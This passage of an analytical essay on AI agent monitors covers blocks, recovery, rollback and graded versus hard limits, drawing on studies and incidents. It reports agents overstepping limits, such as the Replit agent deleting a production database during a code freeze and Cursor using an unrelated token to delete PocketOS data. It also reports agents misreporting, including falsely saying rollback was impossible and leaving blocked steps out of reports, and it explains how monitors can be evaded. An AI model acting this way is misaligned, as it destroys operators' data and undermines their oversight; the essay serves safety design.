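Even when the agent has information about a problem, the operator may not, because the operator often reads only the agent's final report. If that report leaves out an obstacle that blocked the agent's work, such as a missing file or a monitor's veto, the task looks finished when it isn't. For example, an agent asked to summarise twelve files might not mention that it could open only eleven, or it might write "cleaned up the disk" when the monitor had refused the largest deletion.

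The operator can instruct the agent to list every action that failed or ran in a different form from the one requested. The agent may not always comply, so the operator also needs a record that doesn't pass through the agent. The monitor already has a record of what it blocked or changed, and can add it to the end of the agent's report or send it separately. If this record and the agent's account disagree, the operator learns that the agent's reports may be unreliable, as well as what happened during the task.

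Too many notices would defeat the purpose, as the masked alarms on the two A340s suggest. European guidance on cockpit alerts, which BEA cites, allows a system to repeat a suppressed warning after the more urgent one has stopped, if the condition persists. An operator returning in the morning could first see the interventions that changed the result, such as a refused deletion or an email not sent, and see the rest on request. If the agent found another acceptable way to do what the monitor had blocked, a line in the log is probably enough. The important notices should stay visible until the operator has dealt with them, though people who approve nearly every prompt may dismiss them just as quickly.

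### A weaker model under the same name

The company that supplies the language model can also intervene without the operator's knowledge. It could shorten the model's answers, cap the effort the model spends on a request, or send risky-looking requests to a weaker model. In each case, the operator's software receives an ordinary reply, with no error to record.

The effect would be hard to detect from results alone. If an agent completes 80% of its tasks with the usual model and 50% with a weaker one, and the supplier moves one task in ten to the weaker model, the overall success rate falls to 77%. Over 200 tasks, chance moves the rate by about 3 points either way, so the operator could not distinguish the change from bad luck.

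If the moved tasks are all of one kind, the operator is more likely both to notice the drop and to misread it. A company that uses an agent to test its own network security might find that the agent succeeds at only half of those tasks and conclude that the model is bad at security. It might then spend weeks rewriting instructions, when applying to the supplier for access would have helped. As with the A340, the limit may be justified, but the person affected is trying to solve a different problem.

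A supplier has a reason to hide a switch to a weaker model, because an attacker who sees each switch can rephrase the request until the switching stops. But a determined attacker can also look for switches by comparing the quality of the answers, which an honest customer has less reason to do. The supplier could name the model that produced each reply without revealing what triggered the switch. The agent's software could then record the model's name, stop work that needs the stronger model, and mark the results for the operator to check.

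## Recovery after an intervention

An agent that knows a monitor has stopped it still has a task to finish. Recovery, the last of the four tests, has two parts, reaching a safe state and then finishing the task properly, so its rate is a product:

recovery rate = P(safe state) × P(task finished properly, given a safe state)

If 95% of interventions leave the system in a safe state, and the agent finishes its task correctly in 20% of those cases, the recovery rate is 19%, regardless of how many dangerous actions the monitor stopped.

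An agent blocked from deleting the folder "renders_old" could clear temporary files, delete another folder or report back. It could also start moving the folder to another drive and stop halfway, leaving files in both places. All four outcomes count as successes if the only measure is the number of blocked actions. Only clearing temporary files is a full recovery, though reporting back is often good enough.

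### An override that hands the aircraft back

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is very good at the first half of recovery. According to Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s Seven Years Ahead* (2020), it uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Host, in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*, adds that the system first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does not respond, it takes control, flies the aircraft out of danger and returns control to the pilot.

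The manoeuvre is the roll and pull-up that saved the student pilot over Arizona. It starts late so that pilots can still fly low on purpose. A conscious pilot can override it, so it is a hard override only for a pilot who cannot respond.

The system has been in US Air Force service since 2014. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli unit, quoted in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), said it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s by December 2026. The count in 2020 was ten pilots and nine aircraft. The system addresses the largest cause of F-16 pilot deaths, flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, which accounts for 75% of them according to Air Force statistics cited in Lockheed Martin's *F-16 Fighting Falcon*.

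These figures come from the manufacturer and leave out needless takeovers and crashes the system failed to prevent. Still, each save is fairly convincing evidence, since an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has little chance of surviving without help. It is much harder to know what a blocked AI agent would have done next.

Control of an F-16 is easy to return to the pilot after an automatic recovery because one safe state, upright and climbing, suits almost any flight, and the pilot has usually regained consciousness or noticed the ground by then. An AI agent's safe state depends on its task, and an agent that misunderstood the task may still misunderstand it after being blocked. Returning control to that agent is more like returning the aircraft to a pilot who is still unconscious. The F-16's pilot can also abandon a training exercise with little loss, whereas the operator is running the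 agent to get the task done.

### The same rules with and without a second chance

Elkoussy and Perez tested how much it matters whether a blocked agent can carry on. They gave seven models tasks with a fixed procedure, such as calling one tool, then passing the result to a second tool if it exceeds a threshold and to a third if it doesn't. The correct procedures took between 2 and 50 tool calls. Each model made 360 runs in each of three settings, with six runs for each of 12 procedures at each of five difficulty levels.

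Every setting used the same rules. With no enforcement, the researchers only scored the finished run. Under block-and-warn, an agent could override a block by repeating the call, while soft-block ended the run at the third violation of the same rule.

The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfied:

compliance = 1 − (weight of broken rules / weight of all rules)

| Model | Compliance: no enforcement | Block-and-warn | Soft-block | Correct answers: no enforcement | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
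|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
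| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 65% | 67% | 52% |

Elkoussy and Perez write that soft-block was the worst setting for four of the seven models, but the compliance scores in their table show it was the worst for three: Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6. Correct answers fell for every model under soft-block, which is stronger evidence against it.

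The researchers' explanation is that ending a run takes away the agent's chance to repair its mistake. The record of warnings supports this. Under block-and-warn, agents insisted on the blocked call in only about 2.4% of the cases the researchers could resolve, so few runs benefited from the option to override. The larger difference was that the other setting ended runs.

But the compliance score overstates the damage. Many of the rules require a step to happen, so a run that ends early breaks every such rule whose step it has not reached. An agent that stopped after two harmless calls can therefore score worse than one that broke a rule and then finished. The fall in correct answers is real, though, because a run that ends early usually produces no answer.

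Block-and-warn also helped fewer models than its averages suggest. Large gains in correct answers by Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised the average by two points, while the other five models lost some. DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed the rules more closely but got far fewer answers right. Without enforcement, it had often reached the correct answer in ways the rules did not allow. Gemma-4-26B triggered about 96,000 of the roughly 135,000 warnings, but answered slightly fewer questions correctly than it did without warnings.

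The arithmetic tools in this experiment never failed, the agent could call them again without consequences, and breaking a rule harmed nobody. The experiment therefore measures what is lost by ending a run, but not the harm that ending it might prevent. An operator might reasonably leave a task unfinished to stop an agent that has tried three times to send out a password.

Elkoussy and Perez also tried to reduce the need for recovery by training a small model with compliance as part of its reward, since a model that already follows the procedure has fewer interventions to recover from. After training, the model answered 57.2% of the full set of tasks correctly, up from 13.4%, and its average run fell from 50.5 tool calls to 9.1. They tested this on one model and the same kind of arithmetic.

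### The Verifier Tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) is the study of transaction agents that Dantas and colleagues describe. It used simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, handled 165 tasks three times each, with and without a monitor, for 2,970 runs in total.

The monitor was the same model as the agent, with different instructions. When it rejected an action, it gave a reason and the agent could revise. After three rejections in one turn, the system ran the last proposal anyway.

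An agent could finish a task unsafely by changing a booking before checking the customer's identity, making an irreversible change without the customer's explicit consent, or inventing an identifier. In one run without a monitor, a customer declined to give personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The database accepted this, and the agent completed the task on that basis.

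The table compares agents that had no monitor with agents whose monitor had the company's written policy. Safe completion mostly stayed below 5%, even though the monitor caught up to 94% of unsafe actions. Recovery after an intervention ranged from near zero to 21%.

| Model and tasks | Finished, no monitor | Finished safely, no monitor | Finished, with monitor | Finished safely, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
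| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe completion was already close to zero without a monitor, so the monitor cannot have caused the low figures. It did little to improve them, though it may have helped GLM-4-9B slightly on airline tasks.

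The recovery rates are also hard to interpret. They are the share of runs that finished the task after at least one intervention, including unsafe finishes. Runs with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither. The gap is small, and part of it may exist because harder tasks lead to more rejections. Tool errors were associated with a bigger drop, to 13.1%, and runs with both a rejection and a tool error succeeded 7.7% of the time.

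GPT-OSS-20B's near-zero recovery on shop tasks is based on three cases, none of which succeeded. The study also measured recovery after policy rejections, which was 17.4% in the same setting.

Forced acceptance of the last proposal after three rejections affected only 28 runs. When Sah and colleagues reanalysed the data with those runs counted as failures, the number of successes fell by only one. Forced acceptance therefore explains almost none of the unsafe successes, and most of the unsafe actions in the successful runs must have got past the monitor.

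Dantas and colleagues report a 94% interception rate, which is difficult to reconcile with the low rate of safe completion. Their paper defines the interception rate in one place as a share of unsafe proposals and in another as a share of runs. They attribute the low rate of safe completion to agents finding other unsafe routes, but a monitor that often failed to recognise invented identifiers would produce much the same result.

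The "tax" in the title is the extra computing. Agents with a monitor made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many calls to the model and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. These systems also had a separate planning step, which a monitor doesn't need, so monitoring alone would add less.

A better test of recovery would save the simulation's state just before a block and continue from there twice, once with the block and once without it. Because both runs would start with the same task and the same progress, repeated trials would isolate the effect of the intervention. Neither the AgentLTL experiment nor *The Verifier Tax* did this.

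### Newer tests on stronger models

*Think Before You Act* (2026) tested a monitor on eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5. The monitor combines ordinary code, which checks facts such as dates and amounts, with a model that answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation. When the monitor flags a proposed change to customer records, the agent gets the reasons and up to two chances to revise. The proposal after that runs unchecked, so the monitor cannot permanently block a change.

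The share of airline tasks that an agent solved in all three runs rose for four models and fell for two. For Opus 4.6, it rose from 72% to 76%, a difference of two tasks out of 50.

The same measure rose for all eight models on tasks in which the agent helps a customer fix a phone. Opus 4.6 went from 39.5% to 80.7%, and Opus 5.5 from 74.6% to 82.5%. These tasks also had a check that sent the agent back to work if it tried to give up before finishing the troubleshooting steps. Much of the gain may have come from this check, so the gain is weak evidence about how well agents recover from a blocked action. The gain also vanished when a different model played the customer.

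GPT-OSS-20B appears in both this study and *The Verifier Tax*. Without a monitor, it completed about 23% of airline tasks in Sah and colleagues' older study, but in the newer one it solved 48% of them on all three attempts. The newer study used a later version of the benchmark and a stronger model to play the customer. Sah and colleagues' low figures may therefore reflect their test conditions as well as the agents' limitations.

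The newer study also tested whether the reason for a refusal matters. With GPT-4.1 on airline tasks, the full monitor raised success from 50% to 72% in a single trial. Flagging every change once, without checking whether it was valid, left success at 50%. A repeat with three runs per task gave a similar pattern. But with GPT-OSS-120B, asking the agent to look again at every change helped as much as the full monitor. Agents seem to differ in whether they need to be told what is wrong or only asked to look again.

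The monitor can give a good reason only if it has found the real problem. In a sample of 101 incorrect changes, 42 passed all of the monitor's questions, because the questions covered the company's policy but not the customer's request.

### A transfer stopped between debit and credit

Stopping an agent partway through one of these simulated tasks only makes the task fail, but in real work it can do harm. Suppose an agent is moving 100 units from account A to account B with two tool calls, a debit and a credit.

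| Point in the transfer | Account A | Account B | Total | Safe to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debit | 500 | 200 | 700 | Yes |
| After the debit | 400 | 200 | 600 | No |
| After the credit | 400 | 300 | 700 | Yes |

A monitor that judges each call separately could approve the debit and then end the run before the credit, perhaps because the agent had broken a record-keeping rule for the third time. The account would then be missing 100 units even though both decisions followed the rules.

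The best way to recover depends on why the monitor intervened. If the agent forgot to write a log entry, the monitor could let the credit to account B go through and stop the agent afterwards. If account B appears to belong to a fraudster, the money should go back to account A. If nobody knows yet which account should get the money, the 100 units may have to stay in a holding account while a person decides.

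It is better to avoid the problem by having the monitor check the whole transfer before the debit and approve both calls or neither. Databases commonly group changes so that a failure partway through cancels all of them. The agent's tools could do the same by offering a single "transfer" call instead of separate debit and credit calls.

When a transfer is between accounts at different banks, no single database can roll back both sides, and the second bank may refuse the credit after the first has made the debit. The system then needs a planned refund, and the monitor must let it through. A spending cap that counts the refund as another payment could block it.

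### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state, such as a disk snapshot, and rollback means returning to it. The latest checkpoint is not always early enough to undo a mistake. Zhao and colleagues examined 83 failed runs on simulated banking tasks. In 78 of them, the agent had taken a wrong action or left out a required one. The first such mistake came a median of four required steps before the final failure, and in one case it came 26 steps before. Going back one step would often have left the mistake in place. An operator therefore needs several checkpoints, or at least one from before the agent began to make changes.

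Rollback also needs a diagnosis of the error, or the agent may repeat it. In one of the banking tasks, an agent had to deposit a $25 cheque before closing an account. It left the amount out of the deposit call, so the deposit failed and the agent could not close the account. When it tried to repair the run itself, it blamed the account information and repeated the faulty call. A person who saw the missing amount could correct the agent in one sentence.

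With Qwen3.7-max, Zhao and colleagues' repair system fixed 59% of failed banking tasks, while a plain retry fixed about 27%. Across three kinds of task, the figures were 69% and 43%. This is a good argument for diagnosing a failure before trying again. But the benchmark identified the failed runs for the system, and few operators have such a reliable signal.

Some actions cannot be rolled back. An agent can send a second email to correct the first, but the recipient has still read the first one. Other actions can be rolled back, but restoring a whole disk may also erase a colleague's work from the past hour. Limiting the checkpoint to what the agent is changing helps prevent this. It also helps to put irreversible steps last. For example, an agent organising a conference could prepare all the invitations and check the dates and prices before sending anything.

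### A safe place to stop

An F-16's safe state is easy to describe. An agent's operator has to define one for each kind of work, and it should be reachable from every step. For most office or coding tasks, it would probably include these conditions:

- no transaction is half finished;
- no temporary permission or background job is still active;
- the files are saved and usable;
- a written record lists what the agent has done and what remains.

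The second condition is easy to overlook because an agent that has stopped writing commands may have started a program that is still deleting files. Automation can also leave physical effects behind, as it did with the stabiliser trim at Perpignan. The written record matters because whoever finishes the task, whether a person or a new session of the same agent, may know nothing about the earlier steps.

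Reaching a safe state may require the monitor to allow a few more actions. In the bank transfer example, these would be a credit or a refund. After a serious violation, a monitor could limit the agent to a short list of clean-up actions instead of cutting off all its tools at once. But if a malicious web page may have taken control of the agent, a separate program should do the clean-up.

### Reasons and retries

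In one of Sah and colleagues' airline runs, an agent tried to change a customer's flights before verifying the customer's identity. The monitor rejected the change and named the missing step. The agent apologised, asked for either a passport number or an email address and postcode, and finished the task safely. Naming the missing step worked because it gave the agent something to do next. Sah and colleagues suggest that monitors should generally return guidance towards a safe state rather than just a refusal.

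Allowing more attempts is a poor substitute for such guidance, because failures by the same agent are rarely independent. If they were independent, and each attempt had probability p of being acceptable, the chance of success within k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.5, that chance would be 87.5% for three attempts and 98.4% for six. In *The Verifier Tax*, more than 95% of the 2,414 sequences of rejections contained only one rejection. But in the 28 runs that reached the limit of three, the monitor gave the same reason each time, and only one of those runs completed its task.

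A limit of two or three attempts therefore seems sensible, but the operator must also choose what happens when the agent reaches it. Both *The Verifier Tax* and *Think Before You Act* let an action go ahead once the attempts ran out, which would be reckless for an irreversible deletion. AgentLTL's soft-block ends the whole run, and Claude Code returns to manual approval.

A monitor could instead keep refusing the dangerous action and let the agent continue with everything that doesn't depend on it. The agent that cannot delete "renders_old" could still clear the temporary files, then report how much space it had freed and which folder someone needs to decide about. The run as a whole would still need a limit in case the agent kept looking for ways around the refusal. None of these studies tested this arrangement.

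## When to block and when to intervene by degrees

If a monitor blocks an agent from deleting "renders_old", the operator has to wait for disk space, and the wait is worthwhile only if the deletion was risky enough. A small cost model with invented numbers illustrates this trade-off, and one of its results does not depend on those numbers.

### The cost of allowing, grading and blocking

Suppose an action is harmful with probability p and does harm H if it runs. Blocking a harmless action costs B, in lost work and the operator's time. A graded response costs g when the action is harmless, and prevents a share e of the harm when it isn't. If a block prevents all of the harm, the expected costs are:

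- allow: pH
- grade: (1 − p)g + p(1 − e)H
- block: (1 − p)B

Grading costs less than allowing when the odds of harm, p/(1 − p), are above g/(eH). It costs less than blocking when the odds are below (B − g)/((1 − e)H). Both can be true only if:

g/(eH) < (B − g)/((1 − e)H)

H cancels, leaving g < eB. If g is a fifth of B, the graded response has to prevent more than a fifth of the harm, however large that harm is.

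The size of the harm doesn't matter here because a monitor could get the same protection by blocking actions at random. Blocking a random share e of all actions would prevent a share e of the harm, with an average loss of eB per harmless action. A graded response with a higher average loss per harmless action is worse than random blocking, and the better of allowing everything and blocking everything is always at least as good as random blocking.

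With B = 10, g = 2, e = 0.7 and H = 1,000, graded intervention is the best choice when p is between about 0.28% and 2.6%.

| Chance of harm | Allow | Grade | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 10.0 | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| 5% | 50.0 | 16.9 | 9.5 |

If the graded response prevents only 10% of the harm, eB is 1, which is less than g, so the graded response is never the best option. At a 1% chance of harm, its expected loss would be 11.0, higher than that of either alternative.

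The range still depends on the size of the harm. With H = 100,000, grading is best between about 0.003% and 0.027%, and the monitor should block anything riskier. A response that makes the harm almost fully reversible raises the level of risk at which blocking becomes best. With H back at 1,000 and e = 0.99, grading is best from about 0.2% to 44%.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats each action separately, but people and agents respond differently to the fiftieth warning than to the first. If an operator tired as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, e would fall from 0.17 to 0.05. With B = 10, the burden of an approval prompt would have to be less than 1.7 units early in the session and less than 0.5 later.

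The model also assumes that a block prevents all of the harm. An agent that adapts may find another route to the same harm. If a block prevents only a share b of the harm, the condition for grading becomes g < (e/b)B. With b = 0.8 and the original numbers, grading is best up to a 7.4% chance of harm, rather than 2.6%. But an agent that gets around blocks may also get around graded responses, which would lower e.

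Nobody knows p and H exactly. Suppose 99% of harmful deletions cost 10 units to repair and 1% cost 100,000, so the average harm is about 1,010 units. An operator who has seen 50 harmful deletions has a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of having seen only the 10-unit kind. That operator would estimate H at 10 and, under the model, allow any deletion with less than a 22% chance of harm. Experience is therefore a poor guide to rare, severe losses, and an operator should also consider the worst plausible outcome.

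### Deletions that nobody stopped

In July 2025, an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted the live production database behind the investor Jason Lemkin's service during a code freeze, when nobody should change the software. SFist (2025) reports that the agent had ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them.

Another warning would probably have achieved little, since the agent had already disregarded a written instruction. A delay would have given Lemkin time to cancel the deletion and done almost no harm, because no changes are urgent during a freeze. The narrower action would have been to run the command on a development copy. According to Fortune (2025), Replit later began automatically separating development databases from production ones. A veto would also have done little harm. Almost any change to the live database is unwanted during a freeze, so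 p is high and B is low, which favours a block.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He recovered the data anyway, but he might have given up if he had believed the agent. A reversible deletion protects the operator only if the operator knows how to reverse it, so the platform should provide that information, not the agent that caused the loss.

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment (a test version of the service) when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups. The next morning, customers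 arrived to collect cars they had booked, and the firms had no record of them.

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes the incident from the perspective of Railway, which hosted the database. Railway later recovered the data. Its dashboard already delayed every volume deletion by 48 hours, but its API, the interface that programs use, deleted volumes immediately. In May, Railway (2026) announced that the API now delays deletions by 48 hours too.

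That delay would probably have turned more than 30 hours of disruption into a short outage, because Crane noticed the loss quickly and contacted Railway within ten minutes. It would help less with a database that nobody checks at weekends. The deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday.

The other responses are harder to judge. The agent ran the deletion despite general written rules against destructive commands. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If that is true, a specific warning that the volume held live data might have stopped it, although a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence. A token limited to staging would probably have prevented the deletion without a monitor having to judge the command. Crane writes that Railway offered no such limits. Abdelwahab lists several narrower kinds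 of token, but concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious. A veto would have saved the database and left the staging problem for a person to fix.

In November 2026, the law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of other notes. *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that he recovered them through Dropbox. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, adds that Baude was at lunch, so he might not have seen a warning or returned within a ten-minute delay. Dropbox's version history protected him because it kept the files for much longer than he was away and the agent could not reach it.

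A block would have been the best response in Baude's case. Renumbering pages doesn't require deleting other files, so refusing the deletion would hardly have set him back. With B = 1, even a graded response that prevented all of the harm would be better than a block only if it set him back by less than 1 unit. Giving the agent write access only to the lecture notes would also have prevented the deletion, without a monitor having to recognise the mistake.

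Some vetoes would miss dangerous actions. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* relays an unconfirmed claim, from a Reddit post its author has since deleted, that Claude Code removed 48,218 files in 103 seconds in September 2026. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent was rebuilding a test environment containing junctions, which are links that look like ordinary folders, and followed them into the live files.

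A monitor that read only the command's text would have seen a deletion inside the test environment and might well have allowed it. A general warning to leave live files alone would have failed because the agent did not know it was touching them. A dry run that listed the real location of each file could have exposed the mistake. A cap on the number of files deleted could have exposed it too, and at about 470 files per second, a cap of 500 would have stopped the deletion after roughly one second. The cap would have to count files rather than tool calls, because a single command can delete thousands of files.

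Amazon chose a stronger graded response after a disruption in December 2025. According to a Financial Times report cited by Reuters, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a service for 13 hours. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls and says the event affected only a tool that helps customers track their costs. The company now requires a second person to review access to production systems. Recreating an environment can be a legitimate repair, so a veto would sometimes block useful work, whereas a reviewer can ask how long customers will be without the service. But review takes another engineer's time, so g is high, and review makes sense only where a block would be an even greater burden.

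News reports are a biased sample. An agent that heeds a warning and leaves a database alone does not make the news, so these cases probably make warnings look less effective than they are. They also make delays look good, because three of the owners got their data back. But in October 2026, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished television season weeks before its release, destroying months of work (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

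### Three actions that auto mode stopped

Besides the public upload and the excessive billing role, Anthropic's other example from its own staff is an attempted mass shutdown. In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of programs running on a shared cluster of computers). It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The table compares what different responses could have achieved.

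| Action | Warning | Delay | Narrower action | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish an internal report on a public site | Might work if it points out that the site is public | Helps only if someone checks in time | Save the report in a private folder | Prevents the leak; the report waits until the internal drive works |
| Kill processes across 2,000 pods | Could list the jobs that would end | Lets the owners of the jobs object, but any real fault continues | Stop only processes that this session started | Saves the jobs and leaves any fault in place |
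| Take a role with full administrative control | Could name a role that only reads billing data | Little use, because the role is as risky tomorrow | Grant the billing role | Prevents excessive access, but the user still has no billing data |

The public upload is the clearest case for a veto. Anyone can copy a report once it is public, so deleting it later may not undo the leak, and delaying the upload does little harm. The narrower action is clearly best for the billing role because it gives the user what they asked for. The mass shutdown is less clear. The monitor can limit the command to the session's own processes if it can identify them. Otherwise, a veto is safer because the other jobs stood to lose so much training time.

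Anthropic reports that in each case, Claude either found a safer route or checked with the user first. The vetoes therefore disrupted the work much less than ending the run would have. If an agent can carry on after a block, B might be 2 units instead of 10, and a graded response that also loses 2 units could never be the best choice. Making vetoes easier to recover from can reduce the need for graded responses.

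### Combining hard limits with graded responses

A hard limit suits an action that could do great harm, that agents rarely need, and that no delay or substitute would make much safer. Publishing private data is one example. Deleting the last backup is another, because other deletions can be reversed only while a backup exists. Deleting a database does not need a hard limit if the hosting company keeps the data for 48 hours afterward, but it still calls for a graded response.

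When a violation doesn't cross a hard limit, the operator can match the response to the violation. Kachuee and colleagues' system works this way, and they suggest asking the user to confirm ambiguous or sensitive actions. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a monitor that allows an action, warns about it, blocks it or sends it for review. It can also suggest a narrower action. If an agent tries to let every user of a computer change a file, for example, the monitor proposes a setting that lets only the owner change it. The suggestions come from 37 fixed rules, so a risky command that matches none of them gets no alternative.

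The thresholds can also tighten as risk builds up. AgentTrust looks for seven dangerous sequences of actions, such as reading a file of passwords, encoding the contents and sending the result to an outside server. Each step may be harmless by itself. Suppose that sending data out is harmful one time in 1,000, that reading a password file first multiplies the odds by six, and that encoding the contents multiplies them by six again. With the original costs, the monitor should:

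- allow the transfer on its own (0.1% chance of harm);
- grade its response if the agent has read the password file (0.6%);
- block the transfer if the agent has also encoded the contents (3.5%).

Repeated blocks are also a warning sign that either the agent has gone wrong or the monitor has misunderstood the task, and neither is well placed to decide which. After repeated blocks, Claude Code asks the operator to approve commands one at a time. The monitor could instead show the operator all the blocked attempts together and ask whether the agent should continue with its plan.

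A combined design also has to handle failures of the monitor itself. AgentTrust sends an action for review if its code crashes or its language model does not respond. This is safer than letting the call through, as the airline gates do, but an agent running overnight may have to wait until morning for the review.

Crane argues that instructions to a model are only advice and that the services the agent uses should enforce the limits. The PocketOS case supports him, because a delay built into the API applies even if the agent finds a token and bypasses every other check. He also wants destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete. One of his suggestions is typing the volume's name, but an agent can do that. A code sent to the owner's phone would meet this requirement as long as the agent cannot read the owner's messages.

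Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test auto mode, which combines hard denials, softer ones and warnings. The testers hid malicious instructions in 72 scenarios and ran each one ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks, or about two in 2,160, succeeded with the permission checks off, so the test provides little evidence about what auto mode added.

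In the same test, OpenAI's automatic review had more attacks to stop. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with the review on, a reduction of about 69%. OpenAI has since released a new version of the review, which may perform differently.

### The case against many grades

Extra grades bring diminishing returns. In the original example, adding one graded response to a monitor that can only allow or block saves at most 4.95 units per action. Adding a second, lighter response that costs 0.5 units and prevents 40% of the harm saves at most another 0.64 units. The ratio would differ with other numbers, but each new grade is the best choice over a narrower range of risk.

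A monitor that ties each response to a narrow range of risk has to estimate risk precisely. On Yang's 300 test scenarios, AgentTrust chose the expected verdict 95.0% of the time but the expected risk level only 73.7%. Some of the gap may come from the labels, because people can agree that a command needs blocking and still disagree about whether its risk is high or critical. Still, a monitor with a separate response for each of AgentTrust's five risk levels would have responded at the wrong level in more than a quarter of the scenarios.

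More responses also create more combinations to test. Railway's 48-hour delay applied in the dashboard but not in the older API, which the agent used. Deleting through the API also made the backups look unavailable, which helps explain why Crane believed he had lost three months of data. A safeguard that covers only one of two routes can be worse than none if people assume it covers both.

Graded responses can also be too slow. A person can't read an alert and act on it within the nine seconds that the PocketOS deletion took. A warning to the operator is therefore useful only if the system holds the action or can reverse it.

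Intervening too often can also derail a task or lead an agent to overcorrect after it has fixed the original problem, as Zhao and colleagues warn. Their system spaces out its corrections and stops once the repair is complete. With these safeguards, correcting agents during the run raised the repair rate on failed banking tasks by 12 percentage points, or about ten of the 83 tasks. This result supports making a few well-timed corrections rather than none.

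### The case against vetoes alone

Even correct vetoes can prevent useful work. In the AgentLTL experiment, every model lost some correct answers when runs were ended after repeated violations. Designs that combine responses can lose useful work too. Kachuee and colleagues count their system as preserving usefulness if its success rate on harmless tasks stays above the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for an agent with no monitor, so a small loss would still pass.

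Users may also switch off a strict monitor. In the original example, if an action has a 5% chance of harm, the expected loss is 9.5 units for blocking it, 16.9 for a graded response and 50 for allowing it. If a quarter of users turn the blocking monitor off, the average loss rises from 9.5 to 19.6 units. Blocking becomes worse than the graded response once more than about 18% of users disable the monitor. This assumes that everyone leaves the graded monitor on and that careful and careless users are equally likely to disable the strict one.

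The evidence for this behaviour mostly concerns approval prompts. Many Claude Code users turn the permission checks off, and Anthropic says that Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass the checks. People might tolerate a veto better because they don't have to respond to it, or worse because they can't click past it. False alarms from another system can also undermine trust in a veto, as may have happened with the Trident's stick pusher.

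Interruptions also reduce productivity. Anthropic reports that among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25% more code changes for review. Some of that difference may be because the busiest programmers adopted it first, and more code changes do not necessarily mean more useful software.

A user cannot switch off a limit that a hosting company enforces, such as Railway's delay. This makes the limit harder to evade, but also more harmful when it is wrong. Enforcement by the hosting company is therefore best suited to the short list of hard limits, and to delays that cause almost no inconvenience when the action is harmless.
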